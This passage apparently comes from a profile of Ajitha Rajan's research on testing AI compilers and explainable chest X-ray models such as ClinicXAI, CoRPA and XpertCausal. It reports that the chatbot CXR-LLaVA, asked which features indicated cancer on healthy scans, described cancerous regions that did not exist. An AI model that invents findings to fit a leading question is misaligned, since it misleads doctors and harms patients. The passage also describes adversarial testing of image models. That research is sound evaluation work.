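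DiTOX could also miss a bug in ONNX Runtime, the program it uses to run both the original and the optimized model, because the bug could affect both in the same way. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025), by other researchers, reports 16 previously unknown bugs in ONNX Runtime and 40 in TVM, the compiler that FetaFix uses to compare layers. Developers had confirmed 42 of these 56 bugs.

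### What the industry projects produced

Two industry partnerships supported this research. The first was a Royal Society Industry Fellowship with Codeplay, an Edinburgh company that makes programming tools for GPUs and similar chips. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Ajitha Rajan awarded Royal Society Industrial Fellowship* (2021), the fellowship would last two years from March 2022, but it seems to have run until 2025.

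The fellowship was about perception in self-driving vehicles, such as detecting pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights. Rajan was to work with Codeplay's developers to build the group's testing tool into one of the company's products, but Rajan's page lists no finished product. FetaFix credits the fellowship, but its experiments used general collections of photographs, so they do not show that a car's vision is safe.

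The second partnership, RobustCheck, is a 2024–2026 project with Huawei on compiler optimizations and deep learning frameworks. Its results are easier to identify because it funded DiTOX and contributed to FetaFix. The code for both tools and the bug reports to the ONNX Optimizer's developers are public. But FetaFix first appeared in December 2023, so Huawei's money probably supported only the later work on it. Neither paper reports that Huawei has used the tools on its own software.

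Two members of Rajan's group are continuing this research. Aidan Dakhama is testing the correctness of AI compilers, and Yulin Jin is working on scenario-based testing for autonomous driving. If a pedestrian steps into the road in a scenario, for example, the car clearly has to avoid a collision, so the tester has an oracle that doesn't depend on an earlier version of the model being right.

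## What has Rajan's work on medical AI found, and what has Rajan said about safe AI?

A neural network that labels a chest X-ray "cancer" does not show the doctor why. Much of Rajan's medical research tries to explain such labels with explainable AI (XAI), methods that show which features of an input led a model to its output. Rajan's main collaborators on chest X-rays are Amy Rafferty, a member of the Edinburgh group, and Rishi Ramaesh, a radiologist at NHS Lothian.

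### Why heatmaps can mislead a doctor

The usual explanation for an image model's answer is a heatmap, which colors the parts of a scan that most affected the answer. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools, build one by hiding different parts of the image and recording how the answer changes. If the score for cancer drops from 90% to 40% when the tool covers one patch of lung, the tool gives that patch a strong color.

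This tells the doctor which area mattered, but not why. A bright patch over a shadow doesn't show whether the model treated the shadow as a tumor or an infection. The map can also be wrong about which areas the model relies on, because an X-ray with a piece missing is unlike anything in the training data. If the map happens to highlight the right spot, the doctor may trust the model more than they should.

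By 2022, Rajan's group was questioning whether explainable AI was "Helpful or Harmful", a phrase from the title of a workshop paper on breast tumors that Rafferty, Rudolf Nenutil and Rajan published that year. Rajan and five others wrote *Challenges in Explaining Brain Tumor Detection* in 2023. In *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024) cite studies in which heatmaps disagreed with each other, with the medical facts and with a radiologist's opinion.

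In their own example, an X-ray showed a large mass in the upper right of the chest. LIME and SHAP both missed the mass and highlighted irrelevant areas, some outside the lungs.

Explanations in words can mislead too. The team tested CXR-LLaVA, a chatbot for chest X-rays, on healthy scans. It correctly found nothing when they asked whether anything in the image indicated lung cancer. But when they asked which features indicated lung cancer, it often described cancerous regions that did not exist. A doctor who already suspects cancer is likely to ask the second question.

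### A model that has to name its findings

Rafferty and colleagues' alternative, which they later named ClinicXAI, builds the explanation into the model. It is a concept bottleneck model. One network scores the X-ray for each of a fixed list of clinical findings, or concepts. A second, simpler model uses only those scores to classify the X-ray as "cancer" or "healthy". A radiologist can therefore check the findings against the X-ray and, if they are wrong, reject the diagnosis.

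The list came from a consultant radiologist, who read 100 reports and marked the phrases that would matter in a diagnosis. This produced 28 concepts, many of them overlapping or rare. Software then searched the other reports for the same phrases, ignoring negative statements such as "no nodule", so nobody had to label thousands of X-rays by hand.

With 28 concepts, the model's top-scoring finding was correct only 27.3% of the time. The radiologist then grouped them into six: mass, nodule, unremarkable (nothing wrong), and irregularities in the lung tissue, in the hilum (where airways and blood vessels enter the lung) or in the mediastinum (the space between the lungs). That raised the figure to 97.1%, and the diagnoses improved as well:

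| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, straight from image to diagnosis | 84.87% | 72.14% | 0.78 |
| 28 concepts | 82.35% | 70.00% | 0.76 |
| 6 concepts | 94.95% | 93.39% | 0.94 |

(Precision is the share of "cancer" labels that were right, recall is the share of cancers that the model caught, and F1 combines the two. Both concept models here use a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions, for the second step.)

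The researchers preferred precision to recall because they cared most about identifying cancer. That is an odd reason, since recall is the measure that shows how many cancers a model misses.

The researchers ran the same phrase search on reports written by the chatbot CXR-LLaVA, which captured 72.6% of the correct concepts overall but only 48.3% on cancerous scans, the ones that mattered most. Half of the scans were healthy, so the chatbot must have done very well on those. The comparison may unfairly favor the concept model, because its 97.1% figure covers all 2,374 scans, including those used for training.

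The task was also easier than detecting cancer in a clinic. The team used 1,187 cancerous scans and 1,187 healthy ones, and excluded scans showing other diseases. At these rates, the model would flag about 5% of healthy scans. If only one scan in 100 showed cancer, roughly five out of six flagged scans would be false alarms. The team also counted a scan as cancerous if the dataset's automatic labelling tool had recorded a lung lesion, which is not always cancer.

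Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan revised the paper in March 2025 as *Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection*, adding a test of robustness. They altered X-rays with several standard adversarial attacks, which make changes designed to fool a model, and found that ClinicXAI was much more robust to them than InceptionV3.

### CoRPA: altering the findings instead of the pixels

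Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) based the test in *CoRPA* on mistakes radiologists make, such as overlooking a nodule or mistaking one disease for another. Standard attacks, by contrast, usually change an image's pixels without regard to what the image shows.

CoRPA starts with a real X-ray and its report. It converts the report into a list of 17 findings, each marked present or absent, and changes the list at random. It edits the report to match, deleting some sentences and inserting others from real reports. An image generator trained on chest X-rays then generates a new X-ray from the edited report.

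If the original patient has a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), one edit might replace "fluid" with "meniscus sign", the curved upper edge the fluid often has on an X-ray. The disease is the same, so the model should give the same answer. Another edit might add an infection, and the model should detect both problems. The edited report serves as a test oracle, so a radiologist doesn't have to judge each new image.

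The team made 14,360 images from 3,590 X-rays and tested seven widely used image models on them. The models failed on 47.3% of the images that showed the same disease differently and 88.2% of those with a second disease added. Overall, the models' ability to tell the six diagnoses apart fell almost to the level of guessing.

These numbers probably make the models look worse than they are. When CoRPA added a disease, a model passed only if its top two answers were the original label and the new disease. That rule is reasonable for a patient with two diseases, but more than half of these images started out as healthy X-rays. For one of those, a model that correctly answered "pneumonia" would fail unless its second choice was "healthy".

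The 47.3% figure avoids this problem, but it includes mistakes the models might also have made on the original X-rays. It also depends on the image generator drawing what the report describes. If the generator leaves out the meniscus sign or draws an unrealistic lung, any resulting mistake is counted as the model's.

Rafferty and colleagues also found that the three models CoRPA fooled most easily were the most resistant to SimBA, a standard attack that repeatedly queries a model and adjusts the image. They conclude that general-purpose attacks can miss clinically important weaknesses. This is plausible, but all seven models had overall failure rates between 76% and 82%, so their ranking depends on small differences. All seven were ordinary image models, so the experiment does not show whether concept models like ClinicXAI would do better.

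CoRPA needs little expert time, since the radiologist took less than an hour to identify the concepts. The CoRPA paper and the revised ClinicXAI study both appeared at ICHI 2025, a conference on healthcare informatics. Rajan's University of Edinburgh page lists a best paper award from that conference but does not name the winning paper. Rajan had a third paper there, on predicting what triggers migraines, so any of the three could have won.

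### More diseases and lower scores

In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) extended the approach to several lung diseases with a model called XpertXAI. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), they tested it against a new design, XpertCausal.

Earlier concept models mapped findings to diseases. XpertCausal models how diseases cause findings, and allows for several diseases causing the same one. A radiologist filled in a table of 11 findings and six diagnoses, marking each link as strong, weak or absent. An enlarged heart, for example, has a strong link to heart failure and none to pneumonia. The model learns how strong each permitted link is, but it cannot add links that the radiologist left out.

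To combine several causes, it uses a formula called noisy-OR:

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − η₁) × (1 − η₂) × ...

Each η is the chance that one of the patient's diseases produces the finding, and λ is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason. Suppose pneumonia causes cloudy patches 60% of the time, heart failure causes them 30% of the time, and 5% of people have them for some other reason. The chance that a patient with both diseases has cloudy patches is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 73%.

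The model then works backward with Bayes' rule, which also accounts for how common each disease is. Using the same invented numbers, suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia and nobody has heart failure. Cloudy patches appear in 62% of the patients with pneumonia and 5% of the others, so a patient with cloudy patches has about a 58% chance of having pneumonia.

The team trained and tested the models on 40,083 X-rays with their reports:

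| Model | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
| Same design, links learned from data | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |

(AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often it turns out to be right.)

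XpertCausal came first on all three measures. Its top few findings also matched the radiologists' reports more often than the other models' did. The version that learned its own links shows why the radiologist's table helped. One of its stronger links ran from pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, to "unremarkable", which wrongly implies that a collapsed lung makes an X-ray look normal. The model may have learned this link because reports often describe one part of the chest as normal and another as diseased.

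The scores are far below the 0.94 F1 of the 2024 study, but the results aren't directly comparable, because the new task has six possible labels instead of two and one scan can show several diseases at once. The new task is also closer to what a radiologist does, so it gives a better idea of how well these models might work in practice.

The claim that explainable models are more accurate also depends on which ordinary model they are compared with. InceptionV3 did poorly in this comparison. In the CoRPA paper, five of the seven ordinary models had an AUROC above 0.81 on real X-rays from the same collection, and the best reached 0.848. The labels and the selection of X-rays differed somewhat between the two studies, but a stronger ordinary model might well have beaten XpertCausal.

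Doctors have not yet judged whether the explanations help them. Rafferty and colleagues scored the explanations by comparing them with phrases in the reports, and they call a formal evaluation by radiologists an important next step. One radiologist designed both the concepts and the table of links. The researchers consider this a limited problem because the concepts are standard findings, but another radiologist might still choose some different links.

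### Cancer survival and the projects behind the research

The data for the group's cancer survival models are incomplete because some patients are still alive when a study ends, so researchers know only that those patients lived at least that long. With a simple statistical model, researchers can see how much age or tumor size affects the estimate. A neural network can find more complicated patterns but is harder to interpret.

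Piyush Borole, then one of Rajan's doctoral students, and colleagues addressed this tension in *Can interpretability and accuracy coexist in cancer survival analysis?*, which the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference accepted in July 2025. In April 2026 the journal *Scientific Reports* accepted another of the group's papers, on survival with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. That paper combines microscope images of tissue, gene activity, clinical data and mutation information extracted with help from a language model.

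The University of Edinburgh page lists three funded projects in medical AI:

| Project | Subject | Rajan's role |
|---|---|---|
| KATY, 2021–2025 | Personalized medicine for kidney cancer, funded by the EU | Lead investigator at Edinburgh |
| MANIFEST, 2024–2028 | How patients respond to cancer immunotherapy, led by the Francis Crick Institute and funded by the UK's Medical Research Council | Not stated |
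| CHAI Hub seed project | Explainable detection of chest disease in NHS scans | Not stated |

CHAI stands for Causality in Healthcare AI, a research hub that also funded XpertCausal.

### What Rajan has said about safe AI

Rajan and Desmond Higham edited "Safe, secure and robust AI for safety-critical systems", a theme issue of the Royal Society's journal *Philosophical Transactions A* published in July 2026. Higham introduced it in a blog post for the society. The articles cover subjects including self-driving cars, weather forecasting, chest X-rays and age verification. In one, technologists at Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, argue that developers should put users' safety at the center of AI design.

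Higham's post defines the three words in the title. Safety means that an AI system meets its functional requirements and works reliably. Security means that it withstands malicious or accidental disturbances. Robustness means that it adapts to changes in its training data or operating environment. For a self-driving car, safety would include braking for a pedestrian, security would include resisting a doctored road sign, and robustness would include coping with snow.

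This definition of safety is a software engineer's, and it is only as good as the requirements. In the Minnesota studies, a flight guidance model met all 293 of its requirements, but some of them turned out to be weak. The definition is also narrower than "AI safety" as commonly used, which includes the danger that very capable systems might escape human control.

The post quotes Tamara Kolda, who wrote an opinion piece for the issue, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Kolda argues that language models are functions that cannot think or reason, and LeCun argues that they are not a path to human-like intelligence. Higham alone signed the post, and co-editing the issue does not mean Rajan shares their views.

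Rajan's public statements, such as a short note on a University of Edinburgh robotics page, mostly list research interests. The profile *Ajitha Rajan (Collaborator)*, on the university's assistive autonomy site, mentions "a strong interest in developing trustworthy AI", especially for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Rajan's group presented early work on the robustness of image models at a workshop on machine learning safety in December 2022.

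None of these pages contains a statement by Rajan on how governments should regulate AI, on systems much more capable than today's, or on catastrophic risk. The closest is in the 2024 lung cancer paper, where Rafferty and colleagues write that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, to make transparent and traceable decisions. They cite the Act to explain why hospitals need explainable models, but they take no position on the law itself.
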